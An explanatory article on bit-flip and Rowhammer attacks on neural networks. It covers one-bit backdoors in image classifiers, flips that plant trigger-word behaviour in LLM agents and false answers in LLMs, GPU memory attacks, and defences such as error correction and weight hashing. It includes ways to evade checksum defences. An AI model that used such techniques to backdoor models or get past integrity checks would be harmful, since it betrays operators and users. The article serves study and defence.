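| Images | Classes | Network | Accuracy before the flip | Points lost | Attack success rate |
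|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered benign accuracy by 0.06 points. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a loss of 0.01 points is one image. The largest loss, on traffic signs, is about 20 images out of roughly 12,000. The method also worked on four other pairings of network and dataset, with success rates of at least 99.8%. One of these was a CIFAR-10 network with a higher starting accuracy of 94.46%.

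Li, Meng and colleagues kept only the combinations of flip and trigger that had worked on all their sample images and barely reduced accuracy. They then measured success on separate test images, so these averages are sound, but they show what an attacker can achieve by testing flips in advance, not what a typical flip does.

Li, Luo and Zeng, three of the same researchers, built SOLEFLIP, a version for quantised classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0 points, which could be up to 0.05 before rounding. They tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks included a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches.

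The quantised result is in one way the more surprising of the two, because integer storage limits how large a flipped weight can become.

OneFlip's attacker needs the network's weights and design and a small set of ordinary images (1,024 in the tests), but no access to the training data or the training process. The attacker must also run a program on the machine that holds the model in memory, and feed the model images containing the trigger. The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes the same kind of access to memory. Li, Meng and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their weights secret and an attacker may struggle to get onto the same machine. OneFlip also assumes that the attacker can flip exactly the chosen bit and no others, which Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise as unrealistic in *ROBBIN*.

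### Where the behaviour comes from

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying many internal signals by weights and adding up the products. The classifier then picks the class with the highest score. The trigger makes one of these signals very large, and the altered weight makes that signal raise the target class's score.

Li, Meng and colleagues illustrate this with round numbers. A signal that is normally 0.1 rises to 10 when the trigger is present, and the flip changes the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. The signal then adds the following to the target class's score:

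| | Original weight, 0.75 | Flipped weight, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, signal 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Image with trigger, signal 10 | 7.5 | 15 |

The flip adds 7.5 to the score when the trigger is present, but only 0.075 on an ordinary image. That is too little to change most decisions, so the flip largely preserves benign accuracy.

The trigger alone usually isn't enough, because the large signal feeds into the other classes too. If another class has a weight of 0.8 for this signal, the trigger adds 8 to that class's score but only 7.5 to the target's. After the flip, the trigger adds 15 to the target's score, so the model picks the target if the other signals contribute about equally to each class.

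Li, Meng and colleagues also measured the attack success rate with only the flip and with only the trigger.

| Images | Expected with no attack | Flip alone | Trigger alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 10% | 10.24% | 14.26% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB | about 2.3% | 3.27% | 4.57% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | about 1% | 1.27% | 1.36% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | about 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.65% | 99.33% |

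The first column of percentages is one divided by the number of classes. The percentages for the flip alone are barely higher, so on ordinary images the altered network almost never favours the target class.

It would therefore be wrong to say that the bit contains the backdoor. A rough count shows how little information one flip can carry. A network the size of ResNet-18 has about 11.6 million weights, or 370 million bits in 32-bit storage. Picking out one of these takes

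log₂(370,000,000) ≈ 28.5 bits of information,

which is less than a computer uses to store a four-letter word. The trigger for a CIFAR-10 image can draw on 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers.

Once the trigger exists, the flip carries even less information. The same trigger can work with flips in several different weights, each of which makes the network assign the image to a different class. Choosing the flip is therefore little more than choosing among classes, which takes about 3.3 bits of information when there are ten.

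The attack uses two things already in the trained network: a signal that a faint pattern can drive very high, and a last layer that turns signals into decisions. After Li, Meng and colleagues trained their networks for five more passes through the data, the old triggers still produced almost the same signals. The average change was below 0.1 on three of the four datasets, though it reached 0.9 on ImageNet.

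Patterns can mislead these networks without a bit flip, but the flip makes them nearly certain to work. Li, Meng and colleagues made universal adversarial perturbations for the unaltered networks, which are fixed patterns designed to push any image towards one class. These succeeded 29% of the time on traffic signs, 34% on CIFAR-100, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

The flip still matters, since OneFlip's triggers do almost nothing without it. The effect is the product of the signal and the weight, so it can't be divided exactly between the trigger and the flip. But in the published illustration, the trigger multiplies the signal's contribution by 100, while the flip only doubles it.

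### When the trigger is an ordinary object

An attacker who has to use an ordinary object as the trigger should need more flips than one who can design the trigger. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed 68 in *FlipVLA*, which used everyday objects to trigger attacks on models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In their main example, the attacker wants the robot to fail at its task whenever a red mug is in view.

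Across two models and four sets of simulated tasks, the attack success rate was between 90.22% and 100%. The robots' success in scenes without added objects fell by at most 1.5 points. The robot completed none of its tasks with the unrotated red mug in view, but 92 to 99% of them with a green, blue, yellow or cyan mug. With an orange mug it completed 65 to 83%, depending on how far the mug was rotated, so the altered model partly responds to colours close to red.

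These flips also relied on what the model had already learned. Zhao and colleagues found that a few existing activations were enough to tell whether the mug was in view. Some of the flips turned these activations into a clear response to the mug, and the others amplified that response enough to disturb the robot's movements.

The comparison with OneFlip is loose because the models, number formats and tasks all differ. This backdoor also only has to make the robot fail, which is easier than making it perform a particular wrong action. Even so, it needs many more flips, as one would expect if the flips had to produce an effect that OneFlip gets from a specially made trigger.

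### Trigger words in language models

A specially designed trigger is harder to use against a language model than against an image model, because an attacker can't adjust a word slightly as they can a pixel, and because the user usually writes the prompt.

In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary words as triggers for attacks on agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and can use outside tools. In one example, the word "sneakers" makes a shopping agent recommend a brand the attacker chose. They allowed up to 50 bit flips in each of six models with 8-bit weights.

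When the trigger was in the user's prompt, the attack succeeded in 92.6 to 99.2% of cases. On prompts without it, the altered agent gave the same final output as the original 90 to 100% of the time. The attack was less reliable when the trigger appeared in text that the agent received at a later step. Success then ranged from 22.2 to 94.4%, and agreement with the original agent when the trigger was absent ranged from 75 to 95%. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the trigger has less influence at this step because the text is longer. For one model, the text was more than seven times as long as the user's prompt.

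The figures for ordinary prompts are probably less precise than they look. Most are multiples of five, which suggests that there were only 20 test prompts and that a five-point difference may be a single prompt. A common word like "sneakers" is also a poor secret trigger, because anyone who shops for sneakers will set off the behaviour, even if few recognise it as an attack.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tried three methods designed for image models, without the specially made triggers those methods normally use. They say that this removes most of the methods' effect. That is true of TBT, the oldest, which succeeded in 0 to 56% of cases when the trigger was in the user's prompt, but less so of Flip-S, which still succeeded in 61 to 89%. *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (2025) reports that Flip-S exceeds 90% success on vision transformers with 50 flips. Methods evidently differ in how much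 they depend on a special trigger, and some of the loss must come from the change of task.

### False answers to chosen questions

An attacker can also change the answer to one particular question without a separate trigger. *TFL* targets two such questions, which ask for the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. After the flips, Qwen3-8B names William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador.

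The attack worked on all three models tested, using 3 to 14 flips depending on the model and storage format. The table gives the 8-bit results. For comparison, the last column gives the same models' scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, after 50 flips from an attack with a different aim.

| Model | Flips | DROP (reading) | GSM8K (mathematics) | TriviaQA | TriviaQA after the other attack |
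|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% | 61% |

*TFL* describes the side effects as minor or almost absent, but gives no scores for the undamaged models in this comparison. Xu and colleagues measured GSM8K scores for the same models before any flips. Compared with those scores, Qwen and Llama lost nothing in mathematics, while the DeepSeek model may have lost 18 points. Part of that gap could come from *TFL* running the DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode off.

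The TriviaQA scores are more worrying. All three are 19 to 25 points lower than the same models' scores after a different attack that flipped far more bits. Unless that attack somehow improved the models' general knowledge, the targeted flips substantially reduced their accuracy on factual questions, even though the flips were meant to change the answers in only two cases.

This may be partly because all the flips in these runs were in the final matrix, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A flip there can raise the score of one token, much as OneFlip raises the score of one class in an image classifier. But a language model uses its final matrix for every token it writes, while an image classifier uses its last layer once per image, so a change that favours "William" after one question has many more chances to interfere with other outputs.

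Some false answers are much easier to plant than others. The first two columns of numbers below come from *TFL*'s tests on Qwen3-8B in bfloat16. The last column shows the average probability per token that the model originally gave each answer, converted from *TFL*'s measure of how unlikely the answer was.

| Chosen answer | Flips | TriviaQA after the flips | Original probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
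| William Henry Harrison | 1 | 49% | about 1 in 1,800 |
| "Sakiko" as the president | 8 | 33% | about 1 in 5 million |
| Chimborazo | 3 | 62% | about 1 in 50 |
| "Mount Anon" | 14 | 36% | about 1 in 1.3 million |

Planting the two implausible answers together took 32 flips, compared with four for the plausible pair. This fits the argument that a few flips can bring out what a model has already learned. The model already associates Harrison with the American presidency, so a small change is enough to make that name the top answer. It has no such association for "Sakiko", so the flips have to change more and cause more damage. An answer's original probability only roughly predicts how many flips it needs, though, since Chimborazo started out far more likely than Harrison and still took more.

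One flip was therefore enough to make a language model give a chosen false answer to one question. *TFL* tested only two target questions, so it can't establish a general success rate. When the search could choose bits anywhere in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four flips produced both false answers but also reduced accuracy to 0% on GSM8K and 6% on TriviaQA. Benign accuracy is meant to catch this kind of damage. Judged by the target questions alone, the four flips would be a better result than the 13 in the table.

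Published bit flips have also weakened the safety refusals of language models.

### How far the "first" claims reach

Roy and colleagues report that earlier backdoor methods needed 84 flips, and then 12, for a small quantised classifier. A single flip is a large improvement, but claims to be first need to specify the type of model. The official abstract of *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* calls OneFlip the first one-bit backdoor attack on full-precision models. One published abstract of *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* makes the same claim for SOLEFLIP on quantised models. The version on the conference page omits the word "quantized" and claims the first one-bit backdoor of any kind, as do the slides for OneFlip. OneFlip and SOLEFLIP can't both be first in that broad sense. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) credits OneFlip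 as the first only for full-precision models.

The narrower claims are consistent with an older one-bit result. *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that turns a normal-looking model into a malicious one with one flip on average. But the attacker has to take part in training beforehand, and Li, Meng and colleagues point out that the flip changes the answer for only one chosen input. OneFlip doesn't require the attacker to take part in training, and its trigger works on nearly any image.

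OneFlip and SOLEFLIP both make a network choose one label from a fixed list, which had at most 1,000 labels in the OneFlip tests, and both let the attacker design the pattern added to the image. Even for this task, *BridgeHammer* (2026) says only that one flip can be enough "on some models". The closest equivalent in a language model would be a word that produces a chosen response in any prompt that contains it. Wang, Wu and colleagues come nearest to this in their work on shopping agents, but in the model where they varied the number of flips, the attack needed about 40 to approach its best success rate.

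## Whether such flips happen in real hardware

Bits flip in working computers, sometimes by accident and sometimes because an attacker disturbs the memory. Most of the experiments described so far changed the stored numbers in software, so they do not show how often a damaging flip would happen by accident or whether an attacker could cause a specific one.

### Accidents

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A fast particle, often a neutron produced by cosmic rays in the upper atmosphere, can strike the silicon and release enough charge to flip the bit. The strike usually doesn't damage the chip, and the wrong value lasts only until the computer overwrites it.

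A strike typically flips one bit or a few neighbouring ones, so it resembles the random flips that Liu and Chen simulated. By the earlier estimates, one such flip would ruin a model with 8-bit weights in fewer than one in three million cases, and a bfloat16 model in up to about 6% of cases. Most servers also have memory that corrects a single flipped bit before any program reads it.

Faulty processors are harder to guard against. A processor with a manufacturing defect may occasionally get a multiplication wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) points out that error-correcting memory doesn't catch these mistakes, because it protects numbers only while they are stored, and these were already wrong when they were computed. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the heavy workload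 of training can also bring out weaknesses that factory tests miss.

*LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, or one every nine days, and that Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts Meta's unexpected interruptions from all causes at 419 over the same period, on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), so silent corruption caused about 1.4% of the interruptions. At that rate, a single GPU would cause one such interruption about every 400 years on average. The real rate of silent corruption is at least this high, because the count includes only the corruption that engineers noticed.

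These training runs took place before 2025, and newer figures are scarce. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 new AI processors that had 5.52 disruptions a day when it first went into use. That is up to seven times Meta's rate per processor. But the figure covers every kind of failure in newly deployed hardware, so it doesn't show whether silent corruption has become more common.

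Accidental hardware errors don't look much like a single flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million simulator hours. Some of the wrong results were infinite, zero or "not a number". Others had flipped bits, usually more than one.

When a finished model is running, a faulty processor also corrupts activations rather than stored weights, so the error affects only the current answer unless the fault recurs. During training, a faulty processor can do lasting harm, because a wrong gradient changes the weights and the next saved copy of the model includes that change.

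### Rowhammer and error correction

Rowhammer lets a program flip bits in memory that it has no permission to write. Main memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. The charge slowly leaks, so the computer refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row over and over makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Newer memory chips monitor for heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

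Error-correcting code (ECC) is a second line of defence. The memory stores extra check bits with the data and uses them to detect and repair errors. A toy version stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111:

| Flips in a stored 0000 | What the memory reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | restores 0000, the nearest valid pattern |
| 2 | 0011 | reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally near |
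| 3 | 0111 | "restores" 1111, which is wrong |

Real error-correcting codes use far fewer extra bits, but the common type works on the same principle. Any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits, so the memory can correct one flip and detect two. Three flips can bring the data within one bit of a different valid pattern. The memory then flips that last bit, which produces the wrong pattern, and reports only a corrected error.

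### What an attacker needs

In a simulation, the experimenter can flip any bit at will. A Rowhammer attacker needs three things that limit this freedom.

An attacker who searches for a damaging bit needs access to the model's weights, which rules out models whose developers keep them secret. The attacker may not need the weights of the exact model being attacked, though, because Wang and colleagues found that bits chosen in a language model were still damaging in vision-language models built on it. An attacker who only wants to break a floating-point model may not need the weights at all, since flipping almost any top exponent bit could be enough.

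The attacker must also run code on the machine that holds the model in memory. A customer who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't do this. Someone who rents time on a shared GPU might be able to, and so might someone whose malicious software the model's owner installs. Many published results assume that attacker and victim share a cloud machine, so they don't apply to a company that runs its model on its own hardware and trusts everything else running there.

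Finally, the chosen bit has to be in a cell that can flip. Manufacturing differences make some cells weaker than others, and even two chips of the same model have different weak cells. Roy and colleagues cite a figure of 0.05% of cells for ordinary computer memory. Guo and colleagues found 52 bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that would each push its accuracy below chance. If the model were loaded into such memory at random, the chance that at least one of the 52 landed in a weak cell would be

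1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵² ≈ 2.6%.

The real chance is lower because the cell must also flip in the right direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A backdoor that depends on one particular bit would have a chance of at most 1 in 2,000. Attackers can improve these odds by influencing where the operating system puts the model in memory, and Roy and colleagues say that attacks of this kind commonly assume such control. Whether a simulated flip would work in practice depends heavily on that assumption.

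### Flips in graphics memory

For a decade, Rowhammer research dealt with the main memory of ordinary processors, but large models mostly run from a GPU's separate memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) caused the first Rowhammer flips in graphics memory, on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. One flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. It changed the exponent of a weight, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

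So a single exponent-bit flip can cause a collapse in real hardware as well as in simulations. But GPUHammer found only about 16 weak cells per gigabyte. An 8-billion-weight model in bfloat16 fills about 15 gigabytes, so it would cover about 240 weak cells, and about 15 of those would hold a top exponent bit. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model therefore has several chances, but the chance that one particular bit sits in a weak cell is about 1 in 540 million, unless the attacker can move the model around in memory.

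Error correction stopped GPUHammer completely. In a July 2025 security notice, Nvidia said that turning on error correction "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). Several stronger attacks followed in the first half of 2026, including two that took control of the whole computer through its graphics card (Schneier on Security, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, 2026). The best of these attacks found 758 flips per gigabyte, and error correction still stopped them all.

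In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more intense form of Rowhammer on four Nvidia workstation cards. With error correction off, they attacked four sections of each card's memory for 24 hours per section, and they repeated the test with their 2025 method.

| Card (all GDDR6) | Flips, 2025 method | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |
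| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |

Cards like these probably protect memory in groups of 16 bytes, each with one byte of check bits. Among the recorded flips, Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two flips, which error correction could have detected but not repaired. They also found two groups with three flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the groups with two flips and both groups with three.

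Chance alone nearly explains these numbers. The memory tested on the A5000 contains about 16.8 million groups. If 94,389 flips fell on them at random, the expected number of doubles would be

94,389² / (2 × 16,800,000) ≈ 265,

which is not far below the 306 that Lin and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 69 for the other three cards together, compared with 81 in the experiment. Doubles grow with the square of the number of flips, so error correction can look perfect against a weak attack and still fail against a stronger one. At GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte, one would expect a single double in about 500,000 gigabytes of memory.

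Lin and colleagues then repeated the attack with error correction on, but only on the A6000. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that left error correction off and did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) therefore wrongly reports that the attack beat error correction on all four cards.

The Hacker News reports that a day of attacking one section of memory on the A6000 produced 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it silently turned into a wrong value. That is about one detected error every two hours, although the introduction to *GPUThor* gives an average of one an hour. Each detected error ends every job on the card and leaves it unusable until someone resets it. After nine such errors in one section of memory, the card can report itself as defective.

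In a more serious attack, Lin and colleagues changed the tables that a GPU uses to find data in its memory, which gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer even with error correction on. Both single-bit and double-bit errors helped, because the GPU doesn't stop immediately when it detects a double-bit error.

The consequences for neural networks are mostly indirect. An attacker using Rowhammer alone would need at least three flips in the same 16 bytes to make a lasting, silent change to one chosen weight, and the memory's false repair would have to produce the desired value. Lin and colleagues found only two triples in more than a gigabyte of tested memory. But an attacker who has taken over the computer can write any value to any weight, so the number of bits that must change no longer matters.

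### Which kinds of memory

In new guidance issued in August 2026, Nvidia acknowledged the flips on the four GDDR6 cards and reported that the same attack caused none on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested, according to CyberInsider (2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is used in the data-centre GPUs that train most large models. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises the guidance for its members and tells them to keep error correction on but not to treat it as a complete defence. It adds that the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti also use GDDR6, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed that they are vulnerable.

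| Memory | Where it is used | Rowhammer flips |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, DDR4, DDR5 | main memory of ordinary computers | yes |
| GDDR6 | workstation and some cloud GPUs | yes, on all four cards tested |
| GDDR6X | some gaming and workstation GPUs | none seen |
| GDDR7 | newest gaming and workstation GPUs | none seen |
| HBM2e | data-centre GPUs | none seen |

A test that finds no flips does not show that the memory is safe. Lin and colleagues tuned the attack to the defences of GDDR6, and other memory has different defences that may need a different attack. Even on GDDR6, the number of flips depended heavily on the method. The 2025 method caused 22 flips on an A6000, and GPUThor caused more than 57,000.

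In 2025 The Hacker News reported that the newer H100 and RTX 5090 GPUs were unaffected because their memory chips have built-in error correction. This gives some protection but doesn't guarantee it, since Lin and colleagues cite attacks that flipped bits in DDR5 main memory, which also has built-in error correction. The Next Web relays a report that *GPUThor* describes a takeover as possible on the A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM. If demonstrated, such an attack would affect far more AI systems than attacks on the four workstation cards, but all the flips published so far are in GDDR6.

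### Backdoors on real memory chips

Rowhammer flips every weak cell that it disturbs enough, including cells the attacker doesn't want to change. These extra flips add to the damage if the attacker is trying to ruin the model, but they can spoil a backdoor.

Roy and colleagues measured the effect of these unintended flips. They ran OneFlip, the one-bit backdoor for full-precision image classifiers, on three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules in a desktop computer, one each from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. In OneFlip's own tests, the backdoor had almost always worked and had barely reduced accuracy.

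| Classifier | Memory module | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Micron | 90.2% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20 | Samsung | 90.2% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16 | SK Hynix | 93.3% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16 | Micron | 93.3% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16 | Samsung | 93.3% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

Only the smaller network on the SK Hynix module kept most of its accuracy. Cells flipped in 7% of that module's 4-kilobyte blocks, compared with 37% for Micron and 61% for Samsung. Extra flips are especially harmful here because the weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, and a stray flip can hit an exponent bit.

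The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues used the same level of hammering for every method, and chose it to produce enough flips for a backdoor that needs many. An attacker who needed only one flip could perhaps hammer less and cause less damage. Still, the drop from 93% to 52.5% shows that a simulated result for one bit doesn't carry over directly to a real chip.

Their own method, ROBBIN, starts from the flips that a particular memory module will produce and builds the backdoor from them. It reached an attack success rate of about 90% on all three modules and kept ordinary accuracy above 83%. This is good evidence that Rowhammer can plant a working backdoor on real hardware, but not that a single flip is enough, because ROBBIN used between 70 and 434 flips in the 8-bit versions of the networks.

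Much of the attack's success also comes from the trigger, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. With no weights changed, the patch made the 8-bit ResNet-20 choose the attacker's class 62% of the time and the full-precision version 49% of the time. On the Micron module, the flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%. OneFlip's trigger had almost no effect without its flip, so the two attacks' success rates aren't directly comparable.

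ROBBIN is also hard to carry out, because the attacker must first map the weak cells in the victim's own memory and then control where the model's data goes. It is suited to attacking a service that keeps the same model on the same machine for a long time. The flips affect only the copy in memory, so reloading the model from disk removes both the flips and the evidence of them.

Attacks on larger networks also seem feasible. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, ROBBIN succeeded 84.4% of the time with CIFAR-10 images and 97.7% with ImageNet, and reduced accuracy by slightly less than four points in each case. Roy and colleagues leave language models to future work.

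### Changing weights without Rowhammer

An attacker with enough control over a computer can change a model's weights without disturbing the memory cells. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that altered a chatbot's weights after the computer had loaded them. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that in one case the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and in another it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

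The weak point was the software and firmware around the model. Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that a running model depends on an operating system, drivers and several small control processors, and that an attacker who compromises one of these may be able to change the model. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a "sufficiently privileged component" can do this after the usual checks on the model's files.

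Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The two positions are compatible, because Eclypsium shows what an attacker could do after gaining privileged access, and Nvidia argues that a well-protected system would deny that access.

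Press accounts of the demonstration don't give the number of weights that Eclypsium changed. We could learn little about the attack's difficulty from the number, because a program that can write to the model's memory can change a million weights as easily as one. The demonstration is therefore evidence that attackers may be able to reach stored weights, but it isn't evidence that changing one bit is enough to make a chatbot give dangerous advice.

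### Attacks outside the laboratory

All publicly documented Rowhammer attacks on neural networks have been research experiments. The experiments used commercial hardware, including rented cloud cards, but the researchers attacked only their own data and models.

This absence is only moderately reassuring. A flip in memory doesn't change the model's file, and a restart erases it, so a victim might mistake a strange answer for an ordinary model error. GPUThor would be easier to notice with error correction on, because it crashes the card every hour or two and each crash leaves a record. The Next Web also reported that Lin and colleagues planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, so later attackers may not have to repeat their research.

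A more likely reason for the lack of known cases is that attackers who can already run code next to a valuable model often have easier options, such as stealing data or replacing the model's file. Rowhammer is most attractive to someone who shares a GPU with the victim but has no other way in, and the published attacks are most practical on GDDR6 cards without error correction.

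## What protects a model, and at what cost

A defence against bit flips can stop the flip, detect it, limit its effect, or prove in advance how much harm it could do. Developers usually test a defence with random faults, and often with flips chosen by an attacker who doesn't know the defence is there. *Aegis* (2023) sets the harder standard that a defence should also withstand an attacker who knows how it works. One of its examples is SDN, an image classifier with early exits, which let it give its answer from an intermediate layer. Attackers who also targeted the exits defeated SDN, and under one such attack it did worse than an undefended network.

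### Keeping the bits from flipping

Error-correcting memory prevents most flips from reaching the model and requires no change to the model. Until GPUThor, the record of graphics memory supported the argument that this makes other defences unnecessary, because a fatal bit does no harm if the memory always returns the right value.

Error correction sometimes fails. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites ECCploit, a 2019 attack that got past the error correction of ordinary main memory, and a 2023 field study of DDR4 memory in which the usual codes could not handle a substantial share of the faults. Many small devices have no error correction, as Xu and colleagues point out. Error correction also doesn't help if the processor miscalculates or an attacker controls the computer.

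Error correction is still the obvious first step, since it turns most attacks into a corrected error or a crash. But these failures justify a second defence wherever a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

### Checking the stored weights

The simplest way to detect a flip is a checksum, a short number computed from a longer list. Suppose four stored weights are 5, −3, 12 and 7. The computer saves their sum, 21, before the model goes into use. If the sign bit of the first weight flips, the 5 becomes −123 and the sum becomes −107, which no longer matches the saved value. Any change to a single weight changes the sum, but two changes can cancel. If the lowest bits of the 5 and the 12 both flip, the weights become 4 and 13, and the sum is still 21.

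RADAR, a defence from 2021, keeps a checksum of two or three bits for each group of weights. An informed attacker can evade it by flipping a second bit in the same group so that the checksum stays the same. Liu and Chen tested this on three language models, each with a known fatal flip, and one compensating flip was enough to hide the fatal one in all three. *DeepNcode* (2024) adds that RADAR assumes the attacker can't change the checksums.

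A hash function is a stronger checksum, because changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the result. Guo, Liu and colleagues' *ModelShield* hashes every layer of an image classifier after each calculation, before the user gets the answer. With the standard SHA-256 function, the check took 164 milliseconds for a network that took 21 milliseconds to classify an image. A simpler hash function cut the check to 22 milliseconds, and splitting each layer into chunks that the GPU hashes in parallel cut it to 0.37 milliseconds.

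Hashing n blocks of data one after another takes about n steps. If the data is split into √n chunks, the GPU can hash all the chunks in parallel in about √n steps, then combine the results in about another √n. For 10,000 blocks, that is about 200 steps instead of 10,000.

An informed attacker might try to change the stored hash to match the altered weights. Guo and colleagues argue that Rowhammer can't do this, because about half the hash's bits would have to change, some from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, while the cells in one memory row flip in only one direction. They didn't test this argument, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who has taken over the computer and can write any hash.

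Scanning the billions of weights in a language model may be practical, although Xu and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding. In *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, but a GPU was up to 269 times faster, which suggests about a tenth of a second for 8.6 gigabytes. At that speed, checking an 8-billion-weight model in bfloat16 would take about 0.2 seconds. The same GPU would need at least four seconds to write a 200-token answer with that model, because it has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights for each token. Checking after every answer would therefore add roughly 5% to the running time.

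A check on the weights doesn't cover the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, which servers often save and reuse for later requests. Because of this reuse, one bit flip in the saved data can affect many answers. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of this data when the model completes it and again at every reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and computes it again.

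### How often to check, and what to compare

If a server answers two prompts a second and checks its weights every ten minutes, a flip will go unnoticed for five minutes on average, during which the server will send 600 answers. Checking the weights before sending each answer removes this delay.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals can also be safe, because the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU needed about 30 hours per section of memory to produce an effective flip. That argument is now out of date, because GPUThor caused a flip about every six seconds on the same type of card with error correction off.

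An operator could ask the model questions with known answers instead of checking the weights. This would expose a collapsed model at once but would probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary questions rarely contain the trigger.

LM-Fix is more sensitive because it runs a fixed text through the model and checks whether the numbers in the last layer's output exactly match a saved copy, instead of comparing the model's answers. This check can reveal even a backdoor flip like OneFlip's, which slightly raises one score on ordinary inputs.

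Tahmasivand and colleagues tested LM-Fix on ten model versions, making 500,000 random bit flips in each, one at a time. With a fixed text of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. With a single token, it detected only 8% to 48%. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

LM-Fix also detected every variant of two published attacks that used 5 to 25 flips, but neither attack was designed to avoid it. It also cannot detect a change in a weight that the fixed text never uses. All ten model versions tested were dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, the unused weights would include those of every expert that handles none of the test tokens.

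### Restoring the right values

When a check fails, the simplest repair is to reload the model from disk, which restores every weight exactly if the file is genuine. With Sentry, the developer signs a hash of the model, and the user's GPU verifies the signature as the model loads. This catches earlier tampering but not later bit flips. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how to check a model too large for the GPU's memory by hashing it one chunk at a time.

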